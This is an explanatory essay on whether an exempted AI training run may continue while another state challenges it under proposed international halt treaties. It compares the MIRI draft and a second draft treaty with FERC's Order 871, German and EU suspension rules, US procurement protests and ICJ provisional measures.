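# Whether an approved AI training run may proceed while a challenge is pending

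## Exemptions from a training halt and what happens when one is disputed

An international halt on large AI training runs is a proposed agreement under which each state would forbid, on its own territory, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. No such halt is in force. Existing drafts allow for exemptions, for instance for medical models or self-driving cars, and one state may object to another's exemption. Deciding the objection takes time, and the training run may need only a few weeks or less. A halt with exemptions therefore needs a rule on whether the run may start or continue while the objection is pending.

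The idea of a training halt is at an early political stage, and there is no treaty yet. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that argues for a halt. Even MIRI's *Summary* of that draft is based on a gradual approach. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

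### Runs, weights and thresholds

A current AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at whatever the developer is training it for. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

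During training, developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. A run can therefore stop for a week and resume from a checkpoint, but the checkpoint already contains whatever the model had learned by then.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations in it, abbreviated FLOP. Treaty drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, that nobody can reliably predict this before training. A developer can estimate the number of operations beforehand, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the chips in the building. The number of operations is only a rough proxy for capability, however, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations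 needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. A limit that looks strict today would be lax in a few years if research went on, so someone must have the power to change it.

An exemption is a decision to allow a training run that the halt would otherwise forbid. The applicant is the state or developer that asked for the exemption. A challenger is a state that contests the exemption after the authority grants it.

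### What suspension does depends on the decision under challenge

Lawyers distinguish two default rules for pending challenges. Filing a challenge with suspensive effect stops the contested decision from operating until the reviewing body has decided. If the challenge has non-suspensive effect, the decision keeps operating unless the reviewing body orders otherwise. International courts can issue such orders as provisional measures, which bind the parties until the final judgment.

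Both labels apply to the contested decision, so their effect on the training run depends on what that decision was. For example, a developer might want to train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

Suppose the authority grants the exemption and another state challenges it. The run is lawful only because of the exemption, so if the exemption is suspended, the developer must stop training or cannot start. If it is not suspended, the developer can continue training and may well finish before the reviewing body holds a hearing.

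If the authority refuses an exemption and the developer appeals, suspending the refusal does not help the developer, because the general ban still forbids the run. To train while the appeal is pending, the developer would need provisional permission, which means asking the reviewing body to grant, on an incomplete record, the exemption that the authority has just refused.

Finally, the authority may grant the exemption and then order a pause or withdraw its permission partway through the run. If the developer's appeal suspends that decision, the run continues.

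A single rule for all challenges would thus have opposite effects on approvals and pauses. If every challenge suspended the decision it contested, a rival state could stop an approved run just by filing one, and a developer could lift an emergency pause the same way. If no challenge did, paused runs would stay paused, but runs with contested exemptions would go ahead. Drafters who want the chips idle whenever there is doubt therefore need two rules, so that challenges to exemptions suspend them but appeals against pauses do not. Drafters who want to protect runs that have passed inspection need the reverse. A clause borrowed from a statute about one of these situations can easily have the opposite of its intended effect in another.

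### Permission and restriction in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China lead a coalition. The two states are the initial members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work. The aim is to prevent anyone from training dangerous systems, because once such systems exist, governments would also have to control their use.

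A run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform that many operations. The parties must ban any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already public when the team wrote the draft, exceeded that ceiling, taking about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run, and to any additional training of a model that predates the agreement.

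Under Article IV, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval. Before the run begins, the state reports it to the technical body and provides all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China check on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Training may not start until they have approved it in writing, and either side may withhold its approval or require modifications. The technical body may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints while it is under way.

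A training run above the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a carve-out and must be supervised. A carve-out can also create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe, but either member of the Executive Council may veto a carve-out. The rule on inspectors covers every run above 10²² FLOP, so the medical run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would apparently also need the written approval of inspectors from two rival powers.

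Fewer parties have to agree to restrict training than to permit it, and restrictions take effect immediately, without waiting for a hearing. If monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause one run or a whole class of runs until it considers it safe to continue. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can restart only with the technical body's approval. Under Article III, the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds immediately where inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves a longer period.

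### A disputed run under the MIRI draft

Disputes come under Article XI. A state concerned about another state's conduct notifies that state, the Director-General and the Council. The state in question must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can then have the technical body compile documents, convene closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, make the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII can go as far as military action to destroy chips.

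Articles III, IV and XI contain no rule on whether an approved run may continue while a state's complaint is pending. The more natural reading is that the approval stands, because a complaint is not among the events that Article IV lists as stopping a run. But this reading is inferred from the absence of a rule, and a challenger with a lot at stake would contest it.

In their commentary on Article XI, Scher and colleagues write that they halved the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply, and that even five may be too many. They hoped the procedure would be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. This suggests they expected the challenger to wait, but they did not say whether the applicant should wait too.

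The deadlines also apply only to the state that has to reply; the Council has none for its ruling. This matters because a training run can finish within days. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 5,000 of them, a modest cluster for a leading AI company, would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under five days. The run would be over before the other state's first substantive answer was due. The medical run, three times as large, would take the same cluster two weeks.

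A more basic problem is that Article XI assumes a complaint about another state's conduct, and the Council can use its powers only if it finds a violation. A state whose developer trains under a valid exemption commits no violation. Unless the applicant misdescribed the run, the challenger's complaint is that the technical body should not have granted the exemption, and Article XI provides no remedy for that.

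The effect of a challenge depends largely on who objects. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. The draft sets no time limit for a veto, so one on the tenth day of a run seems possible. It is unclear whether that would stop the run the same day or only prevent further runs under the same exemption. Other states have no veto and may not know about the run, because the technical body has a duty to share information on declared runs with the United States and China but not with anyone else. If another state does find out, it must turn to the Council. The Council takes all its proactive decisions by consensus, and when the run is American or Chinese, the applicant's own government holds one of the two votes.

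The veto may also work in the applicant's favour. It covers all decisions of the technical body, including pause orders, so the draft, read literally, would let a Council member veto the pause of a run in its own country. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this, because so much of Article IV exists to make pauses effective, but the text does not exclude it. The draft also has no rule on whether the pause holds while the Council considers the matter.

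Emergency changes to the thresholds raise a similar problem. Suppose the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 5 × 10²³ FLOP while a developer is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10²³. The change takes effect immediately, and Article III has no transitional provision for runs that inspectors have already approved. The Council has thirty days to confirm the change, which could be longer than the rest of the run. If the developer has to stop and the Council later refuses to confirm the lower ceiling, the refusal would only allow the developer to start again.

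Under this draft, automatically suspending a carve-out when it is challenged could also give other states a legal basis for attacking the data centre. Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits of Article IV without explicit authorisation from the technical body is presumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence. Article XII allows states to act against such attempts, using sabotage or force as a last resort. If a challenge suspended the carve-out for the medical run and the developer kept the chips running for another day, perhaps because the notice arrived late, the run would be above the ceiling, arguably without authorisation, and other states could invoke the presumption. A rule of automatic suspension would therefore need to fix the hour at which the suspension begins and give the developer time to save a checkpoint and shut down safely.

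It would be unfair to make too much of these gaps, because Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration, leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write, and call their numbers guesses. A competent treaty lawyer could close most of the gaps in a page, but deciding what that page should say is difficult.

### A second draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares much of its wording with the MIRI draft. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters warn that they are not "well-versed in international law". The treaty replaces the MIRI draft's coalition with a new International Superintelligence Agency, which has a conference of all the parties and an Executive Council of fifteen. Five of the council's seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security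 Council.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written, from US and Chinese inspectors on site | From the agency; no response within 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer |
| Carve-outs | Technical body, with a veto for each Council member | Two-thirds vote of the Council |
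| Pause orders | Technical body, until it deems the run safe | Agency, on the same terms |
| Keeping an emergency threshold change beyond 30 days | Consensus of the Council | Majority of Council members present and voting, if consensus fails |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Replies to a concern | 36 hours, then five days | 36 hours, then five days |

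If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the developer may start training, even though no official has examined the run or given reasons for allowing it. This approval by silence is an unusual exemption because no official has made a decision for a challenger to contest. A challenger would also have trouble learning that there was anything to contest, because the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it concludes that the training violates the treaty. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably makes states more willing to declare their runs, but it leaves the agency as almost the only check on its own approvals.

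Open disputes over exemptions would be more likely under a two-thirds rule than under the MIRI draft. If all fifteen members vote, ten votes are enough, so an exemption can take effect even if five governments oppose it, and those governments are likely challengers. Under the MIRI draft, a single Council member can block an exemption, so the two powers best able to cause trouble over a run have each had a chance to prevent it. The two-thirds rule makes exemptions easier to obtain, but its dispute clause is the same as the MIRI draft's and has no rule on whether the run may proceed while a challenge is pending.

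This draft contains one right of appeal. The agency may extend its thirty-day review without limit, and a state may appeal against "excessive delays" to the Director or the Executive Council. For the applicant, this is much like appealing against a refusal, because the extension prevents the application from being approved by default and no clause allows training to begin while the appeal is pending.

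### The American bills of 2026

National legislation has moved faster than the treaty drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on the most capable AI models that were before the US Congress or in circulation there by early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They mostly regulate a stage other than training, and none imposes a halt. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, by which time the training run is over. A developer appealing a refusal would already have the weights, and the dispute would concern only what it could do with them.

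The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to regulating training itself. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. Computing power is the obvious input. The draft has the same order of priorities as the MIRI articles. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take eighteen months.

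The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised strong government oversight together with "due process" when they released an outline of the bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not specify what process a developer would get, or whether it would come before or after the order to stop. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the legislative text.

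The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two versions, a July one by Representative Jay Obernolte and a later revision by Representative Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, lists an emergency authority, audits and incident reports among the main parts of the July version. That version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, but does not forbid training above that threshold.

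The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, which would release some models from the law. The change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication, and it would apply only to obligations arising on or after its effective date. A cautious regulator could accept both this slow process for loosening the rules and the fast one for tightening them in Article III of the MIRI draft. But Article III lacks a transitional provision like the bill's limit to later obligations. A similar provision in a treaty, limiting each new threshold to runs that begin after it takes effect, would protect the developer halfway through its 8 × 10²³ FLOP run. It would also prevent the Director-General from using a lower threshold against the run that prompted the alarm, so any action against that run would depend on the power to order a pause.

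Under an American licensing law, developers would bring most disputes, challenging a refused release or an emergency order. Whether an appeal suspends an emergency order matters a great deal, because automatic suspension would let a company block the order by going to court. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues explains whether a halting order would stay in force during an appeal. If the final statute didn't address this, US courts would apply their general rules on when to stay an agency's decision.

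## Automatic suspension or none: the default rule in existing legal systems

Neither treaty draft settles whether a challenged training run may continue. Legislators and courts have faced the same question about pipelines, building permits, forests and government contracts, and have reached opposite answers.

The default rule determines which side must seek a decision while the challenge is pending. If a challenge suspends the exemption, the challenger only has to file a notice, and the applicant must then persuade someone to lift the suspension. If a challenge does not suspend it, the challenger has to win an interim order, perhaps without having seen the applicant's evidence. Winning that order would be hard in a dispute over a training run, because under both treaty drafts most states would have no access to the training code or the data.

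The default rule also determines who bears the burden of delay. If a challenge automatically suspends the training run, the applicant's chips sit idle during the review, whereas if the run continues, the challenger is exposed to the risk it objects to.

If the reviewing body is slow, the default can decide the whole dispute. The medical run from the previous section would need two weeks on 5,000 chips. If the review takes three months and the run is not suspended, the developer finishes training about eleven weeks before the ruling and has the weights whatever the ruling is. Automatic suspension would instead give the challenger a three-month ban without having to prove anything. If the developer had reserved the chips for only one month, it may then lose the run altogether.

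### Gas pipelines in the United States before 2020

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines and gas export terminals in the United States, has used both defaults within six years. A pipeline developer needs two permissions from FERC. The first is a certificate approving the project, which also allows the developer to take land from owners who refuse to sell. The second is an authorisation to begin construction, which FERC issues once the developer has met the conditions in the certificate.

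Under the Natural Gas Act, someone who objects to the certificate must ask FERC for a rehearing within thirty days of the certificate before suing. If FERC does not act on the request within another thirty days, the objector may treat it as denied and sue. The request does not suspend the certificate unless FERC specifically orders a suspension, which American lawyers call a stay.

Under the formal rules, an objector would wait a month at most before going to court, but FERC often answered rehearing requests with a "tolling order", which gave it more time without deciding the request. Objectors could not sue until FERC ruled, though FERC could authorise construction in the meantime. During that time, construction was not automatically suspended and no court could order a suspension.

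The federal appeals court in Washington ended this practice on 30 June 2020. According to Justia's summary of *Allegheny Defense Project v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020), the court held that a tolling order cannot stop a request from counting as denied after thirty days. The homeowners and environmental groups who brought the case gained little, because the court rejected their objections to the pipeline in the same judgment, and the pipeline had by then been carrying gas for more than a year and a half.

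### Order 871

Three weeks before the judgment, FERC had changed its practice. Under Order 871, issued on 9 June 2020, it would not authorise construction until the thirty days for requesting a rehearing had passed and, if anyone requested one, until it had ruled on the merits. The first version of the order set no limit on this wait and applied to every request, even one from the developer about the rates it could charge.

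FERC narrowed the rule in May 2021 with Order 871-B, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Limiting Authorizations To Proceed With Construction Activities Pending Rehearing* (2021). Under the new rule, only requests that opposed the project's construction or operation, or disputed the need for it, delayed construction. Complaints about tariffs no longer did. A challenge to an amendment delayed only the facilities the amendment added, and a challenge to a later order that merely carried out the certificate did not delay construction at all.

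The bar on construction now ended when FERC ruled on the request, announced that it would not rule, or passed the record to the appeals court, and no later than ninety days after the request could be treated as denied. An objector who filed on the last possible day could delay construction until 150 days after the certificate: thirty days to file, thirty for FERC to respond and ninety more. The pipeline companies had asked for the bar to end sixty days after a request, and one environmental group wanted it to last until the courts had finished. FERC said ninety days would give objectors time to reach a court and developers a date to plan around.

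The pipeline company Kinder Morgan objected that this was a blanket stay, although Congress had provided that a rehearing request does not by itself suspend anything. FERC replied that no developer has a right to start building by a particular date. The certificate remained in force, and FERC was withholding only the second permission, to begin construction.

Under this answer, the certificate stayed in force, so a developer could go to court to take people's land while FERC was still considering whether it should have approved the pipeline. Landowners' representatives cited a press report that the developers of a single pipeline had filed 300 such lawsuits in Virginia. FERC therefore added a policy of normally suspending the certificate itself, within the same time limit, when a landowner facing such a lawsuit had protested. Treaty drafters could face the same problem. If a challenge suspends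 only the permission to start training, they need to decide separately whether the developer may use the exemption for anything else, such as acquiring chips.

### How much delay Order 871 caused

The pipeline industry told FERC that objectors had sought rehearing of 240 of the about 1,000 certificates issued since 1999. The time from certificate to permission to build averaged 85 days from 2015 to 2019, according to FERC. Most developers could not have started building as soon as they received a certificate, because they still had to settle the route, complete consultations on endangered species or obtain state water permits.

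These figures suggest that the delay was modest in most cases. If nobody sought a rehearing, the bar ended after thirty days, well before the average developer had permission to build. If somebody did, the longest possible bar would have added about 65 days to the average project. But a developer who was ready on the first day could lose all 150 days, and the average doesn't show how many were ready that early. FERC also noted in 2021 that the industry had not identified any delay caused by the rule, although the rule was then less than a year old.

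### The repeal

In April 2025 the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, the pipeline companies' trade association, petitioned FERC to repeal the rule. On 18 June FERC waived the rule for a year and proposed repealing it. It received twelve comments supporting repeal and eleven opposing it. FERC adopted the repeal on 7 October, and the rule ended on 10 November.

The companies' best argument was about planning. FERC's *Removal of Regulations Limiting Authorizations to Proceed with Construction Activities Pending Rehearing* (2025) records their claim that a developer had to allow for the full 150 days in its schedule because it could not know in advance whether anyone would file a request. Contractors, materials and seasonal limits on construction all depend on the starting date, so a five-month delay can grow longer. Cheniere Energy, which exports liquefied gas, added that its sales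 and construction contracts contain deadlines.

The companies also argued that objectors no longer needed the rule because, since the June 2020 judgment, they could go to court within weeks and ask for a stay. FERC agreed, adding that demand for gas and electricity was growing, partly because of AI data centres, and that it approves projects only after a long review. It concluded that "the default should be for certificate orders to go into effect" unless there were reasons against it in the particular case.

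The opponents replied that FERC had known all this when it confirmed the rule in 2021. The judgment was already a year old, and FERC considered both protections necessary. They argued that court review comes after FERC's own review and that the rule existed to prevent construction while FERC could still change its decision. They also doubted that courts would act before construction began.

The trade association said the rule presumed that FERC had been wrong to approve a project, while the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, an environmental group, said the repeal presumed that FERC had been right. The best way to settle this would be to count how often a rehearing changes the outcome. Holding up every contested project is hard to justify if that happens in one case out of a hundred, but seems easier to justify if it happens in one out of five. FERC did not give this figure in 2025.

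FERC also did not name a pipeline that the rule had delayed. When opponents raised the 85-day average again, FERC answered in its order upholding the repeal (Federal Register, 2026) that it wanted to remove the risk of a five-month delay, whatever the average was. That policy choice is defensible, but it does not show that the rule had kept gas from reaching anyone.

### Whether objectors could get a stay

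FERC's case for the repeal depended on stays being available to objectors who deserved them. The opponents said that neither FERC nor the courts had ever granted a motion for a stay to someone affected by a project. The only exceptions they knew of were four suspensions under the landowner policy. FERC did not dispute this record, but replied in February 2026 that the rarity of stays was "a reflection of the merits of such requests".

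That may be true, but the record would look the same if the test for a stay were too strict or the decisions came too late. FERC cited two stays as evidence that it grants them when justice requires, but both helped holders of hydroelectric licences rather than objectors. One suspended a construction deadline that the licensee could not meet, and the other spared a licensee unnecessary costs. FERC had one better example, a recent pipeline certificate that it had suspended under the landowner policy, which survived the repeal.

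A dispute over a pipeline off New York and New Jersey illustrates the timing. FERC issued a new certificate for the project on 28 August 2025, during the waiver. It announced on 30 October that the objectors' request counted as denied and explained its reasons on 9 February 2026. In July 2026 the court had not yet scheduled oral argument, according to the cover of NRDC's *Final Opening Brief of Petitioners* (2026). The objectors mainly argue that FERC had no power to revive a certificate it had already cancelled. If they are right, the developer never had a valid permission, but no court had considered the argument eleven months after FERC issued the new certificate.

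Order 871 would not have helped the challengers much either, because its ninety-day suspension would have ended in late January 2026, about two weeks before FERC gave its reasons. A time limit on a suspension protects the applicant from a slow reviewing body, but if that body misses the limit, the challenger is in the same position as if there had been no suspension.

### Germany: suspension unless an exception applies

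German administrative law has the opposite default. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO), an objection or court action against an administrative decision suspends the decision. The suspension normally lasts until the decision is final. If the claimant loses in the first court, the suspension ends three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal, so appealing cannot prolong it for years.

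Under Section 80, taxes remain payable and urgent police measures take effect at once, despite a challenge. Other statutes can remove the suspension for particular kinds of decisions. In any other case, the authority can order immediate execution if the public interest or the overriding interest of one party requires it. Except in an emergency, it must give written reasons specific to the case. The affected person can then ask a court to restore the suspension. The court weighs the interests and usually makes a rough assessment of who is likely to win. It can restore the suspension in part, attach conditions, or order the authority to undo what it has already done.

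An exception like the one for police would stop a developer from lifting an emergency pause simply by appealing. An applicant who appeals a permit refusal and wants to act in the meantime has to request an interim order under a different section.

The closest match for contested exemptions is section 80a, which covers decisions that benefit one person and burden another. For example, a neighbour's challenge to a factory permit suspends the permit by default. The factory owner can then ask the authority to order immediate execution, and whoever loses there can go to court. Only someone whose own rights may be affected can bring such a challenge, although special rules apply to environmental associations.

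Germany's parliament has removed the automatic suspension for many of the most frequently contested projects. Under section 212a of the Federal Building Code, a neighbour's challenge to a building permit does not suspend it. Since 2020, the same has applied to challenges to permits for wind turbines more than fifty metres high. A German neighbour who wants to stop such a project must therefore ask the court for a suspension, as an American objector to a pipeline now must. For third-party challenges to construction, the two countries are closer than their general rules suggest.

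### The European Union courts: no suspension unless ordered

Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that an action before the EU courts does not automatically suspend the contested act. The court may suspend the act if circumstances require it, and Article 279 allows the court to order other interim measures. An applicant for suspension must show that its case is at least arguable on its face and that suspension is urgently needed to prevent serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the interests on both sides. International courts use similar tests.

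A full judgment often takes more than a year, so the system relies on interim orders. The president of the court usually decides alone whether to grant one. The president can grant a request before the other side has replied, and can change the order later.

The dispute over the Białowieża Forest shows how quickly a court can suspend an activity while a case is pending. On 20 July 2017 the European Commission asked the Court of Justice to stop Poland from logging in protected parts of the forest. The court's vice-president ordered a provisional halt on 27 July, before Poland had submitted its observations, with an exception for public safety. In November, after hearing both sides, the court confirmed the halt and threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day if it disobeyed. The court ruled against Poland in its final judgment in April 2018. Without the July order, many old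 trees that could not be replaced would have been cut down by then.

The challenger in that case was the Commission, which has a large legal service and had been investigating the logging for more than a year. A small state that learns of a training run from a newspaper would find it much harder to prepare a convincing application within a week.

The EU makes exceptions to Article 278. Under the REACH regulation on chemicals, an appeal to the board of appeal of the European Chemicals Agency suspends the agency's decision. Most of these appeals come from companies that the agency has ordered to test their substances, often on animals. If a company had to carry out the tests before the board decided whether they were necessary, the appeal would serve little purpose.

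### American government contracts: an automatic stay with a deadline

A company competing for a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 imposes an automatic stay with a fixed end date. If the protest comes before the award, the contracting agency may not award the contract while the protest is pending. If it comes after, the agency must order the winner to stop work.

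After an award, a protest triggers the stay only if the agency receives notice of it from the GAO within ten days of the award or, where the agency has to explain its decision to the loser, within five days of the date it offers for that explanation, whichever is later. A somewhat later protest may still be admissible, but it does not trigger the stay. Only companies with a direct economic interest in the contract may protest, and the GAO can dismiss a protest that is frivolous or has no valid basis on its face.

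The GAO must decide within 100 days, or within 65 if it uses its express procedure. The head of the agency's contracting office can override the stay with a written finding that urgent and compelling circumstances require it. After an award, a finding that performance is in the best interests of the United States is also enough. The protester can challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims.

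The "best interests" override has a sensible safeguard against abuse. If the agency uses it and the protest succeeds, the GAO must make its recommendation without regard to the cost of ending the contract and awarding it again. The agency therefore cannot create a sunk cost during the protest and then use it as a reason to keep the contract.

The GAO received 1,803 new cases in fiscal year 2024, according to its annual report to Congress. It decided 386 protests on the merits and upheld 61, or 16 per cent. But protesters obtained some form of relief in 52 per cent of all protests closed that year, mostly because the contracting agency decided to correct something before the GAO ruled. The year before, the GAO upheld 31 per cent of the protests it decided on the merits, an unusually high figure due largely to a wave of protests over one health department contract.

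The gap between 16 and 52 per cent may arise because agencies correct real mistakes early, which is what a review should achieve. It may also arise because agencies give in to weak protests when a concession is faster than waiting up to 100 days under a stay. Both probably happen, and the statistics do not separate them.

### When automatic suspension is tolerable

The argument for automatic suspension is that a review should still be able to affect the work when it ends. An applicant who has nearly finished can also argue that stopping would be wasteful, and reviewers are likely to give that weight. Objectors to FERC's repeal similarly argued that if FERC lets a developer build and then accepts the objection, it has to stop a half-built pipeline, which is worse for nearly everyone than starting later. FERC replied that the national benefits of faster construction outweigh such disruption.

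Automatic suspension delays every applicant whose approval was correct, which may be most of them. The American procurement rules and the later version of Order 871 keep this delay tolerable by limiting how long a suspension can last and which challenges can trigger one. The procurement rules also have an override for urgent cases. Section 80 sets no fixed deadline for the review, which may be one reason the German parliament has made so many exceptions to it.

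These deadlines are far too long for training runs. A hundred days is a small part of a five-year contract, but it is about seven times as long as the two-week medical run. Five months is also short compared with the decades a pipeline will operate. To keep the delay similarly small for an AI developer, relative to the length of the run, a reviewing body would have to rule within days. It would therefore need to have members in office, technical staff on call, and the applicant's file before any dispute arose.

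In Germany and in American procurement, the authority that made the contested decision can also override the suspension by ordering that the decision take effect. This works because a court can reverse the order quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the corresponding authority would be the technical body, which will usually believe that its own exemption was right, and no court could reverse its order. It would be safer for a treaty to give the override to someone who had no part in the approval.

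Any automatic suspension also invites tactical filing. A company that holds an expiring government contract may protest the award of the next one partly because the agency often extends the old contract in the meantime. It is hard to establish how common this is. *FERC nixes rule that critics said impeded energy projects* (Anchondo, 2025) reports that industry and FERC leaders called Order 871 a stall tactic, a charge that environmental groups rejected. FERC noted that the companies had offered no support for the charge. With training runs, the temptation would probably be stronger, because a rival state could gain from a delay even if it expected to lose, and filing would take almost no effort. Restricting challenges to parties with a direct interest would not help much, since every state can say that a dangerous AI system threatens it. A treaty would have to make suspension depend on the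 content of the challenge, for instance by requiring the challenger to identify a specific error in the approval before the training run stops.

### When the absence of suspension is tolerable

Those who prefer no automatic suspension argue that someone competent has already examined the project. If the examination was thorough, the approval is probably right, and a challenger should have to give reasons before imposing a delay on others. The argument is weaker when the examination was superficial, and it hardly applies to the approval by silence in the second treaty draft.

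Even a good approval process makes mistakes, so a default of no automatic suspension needs interim relief that arrives before the work is done. The pipeline objectors had a right to ask for a stay, but by their account nobody in their position had ever won one by motion. At Białowieża, interim relief took a week. An order that takes a week can protect a forest where logging goes on for months, but it would come two days too late for the run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the previous section, which 5,000 chips could finish in under five days. For runs that short, a treaty without automatic suspension would need either an order within hours or an interim hold.

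A fast procedure is also of little use to a state that does not know about the run. Under American procurement law, losing bidders learn of the award, and FERC publishes its certificates, but the treaty drafts give most states no such notice. Unless the authority announces an exemption some days before training begins, a third state with a right to urgent relief might not hear of the run until after the developer has the weights.

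## How the International Court of Justice decides whether work must stop

A treaty on AI training could refer disputes to the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears legal disputes between states. Filing a case does not stop a training run, so a state that wants the work stopped before the judgment has to ask the Court for provisional measures and convince the judges that they are necessary.

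Treaty drafters can change this default. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, an appeal to the Court suspends most decisions of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council, though a ruling on whether an airline complies with the convention normally stays in effect. Such clauses are rare, and without one a challenger has to meet the Court's ordinary test for interim orders.

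### The power to make interim orders

Article 41 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, allows the Court to "indicate" measures that preserve the rights of either party, if the circumstances require it. International lawyers long disagreed about whether a state had to obey a measure that the Court had merely indicated. In its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, the Court ruled that states must obey such measures. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) treats the judgment as a turning point.

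In that case, American authorities had failed to inform two German brothers on death row of their right to help from their consulate. Arizona had already executed one brother when Germany went to the Court on 2 March 1999. The next day the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the other's execution until the judgment. Arizona executed him anyway. Two years later the Court held that its interim orders are legally binding and that the United States had breached this one.

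The Court is usually much slower. It took 44 days from request to order in a dispute over French nuclear tests, 67 days in one over a Danish bridge and 70 days in one over two pulp mills in Uruguay. Under its rules, a request takes priority over all other cases, but the Court normally holds a hearing first, and both sides need time to prepare. The two-week medical run from the first section would have finished well before any of these orders.

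The Court's President can act before the Court meets. Under Article 74(4) of the Rules of Court, the President may call on the parties to behave in a way that allows any later order to have its proper effect. The President needs no hearing for this and can write to the parties within days. But lawyers generally regard the call as a request, and the *LaGrand* ruling covers only orders of the Court. In March 2022 the President sent such a message to Russia a few days after Ukraine had asked for provisional measures, and the invasion continued. A halt treaty could include a binding interim hold that serves the same purpose.

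### Applying the five conditions to a training run

Article 41 does not define the circumstances that justify an interim order, so the Court developed its own test. It introduced the test's conditions gradually between 1972 and 2009, according to Quazi Omar Foysal's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). There are now five, and a request must meet all of them.

The Court can order work to stop only if it appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. It has jurisdiction over a state only if that state has consented, in a treaty or through a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s and the People's Republic of China has never made one, so a case about a training run in either country would need a clause in the halt treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction.

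Even with such a clause, only states can be parties before the Court. A challenger could sue the state where the run takes place, but not the developer or the international body that granted the exemption. That state would rely on its exemption, so the treaty would have to expressly allow the Court to review the exemption.

The right that the challenger wants to protect must be plausible. This condition prevents a baseless claim from restricting the other state's freedom, but the Court has not settled how much a challenger must show. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009), the Court required only that Belgium's claimed right rest on "a possible interpretation" of the Convention against Torture. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), the Court also considered United Nations reports of atrocities against the Rohingya. Massimo Lando's *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International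 Court of Justice* (2018) describes a move towards a higher standard, under which the Court also asks whether the respondent's conduct might breach the right. Saengkrai and Yüksel think the Court may keep switching between the two standards, depending on what the parties argue.

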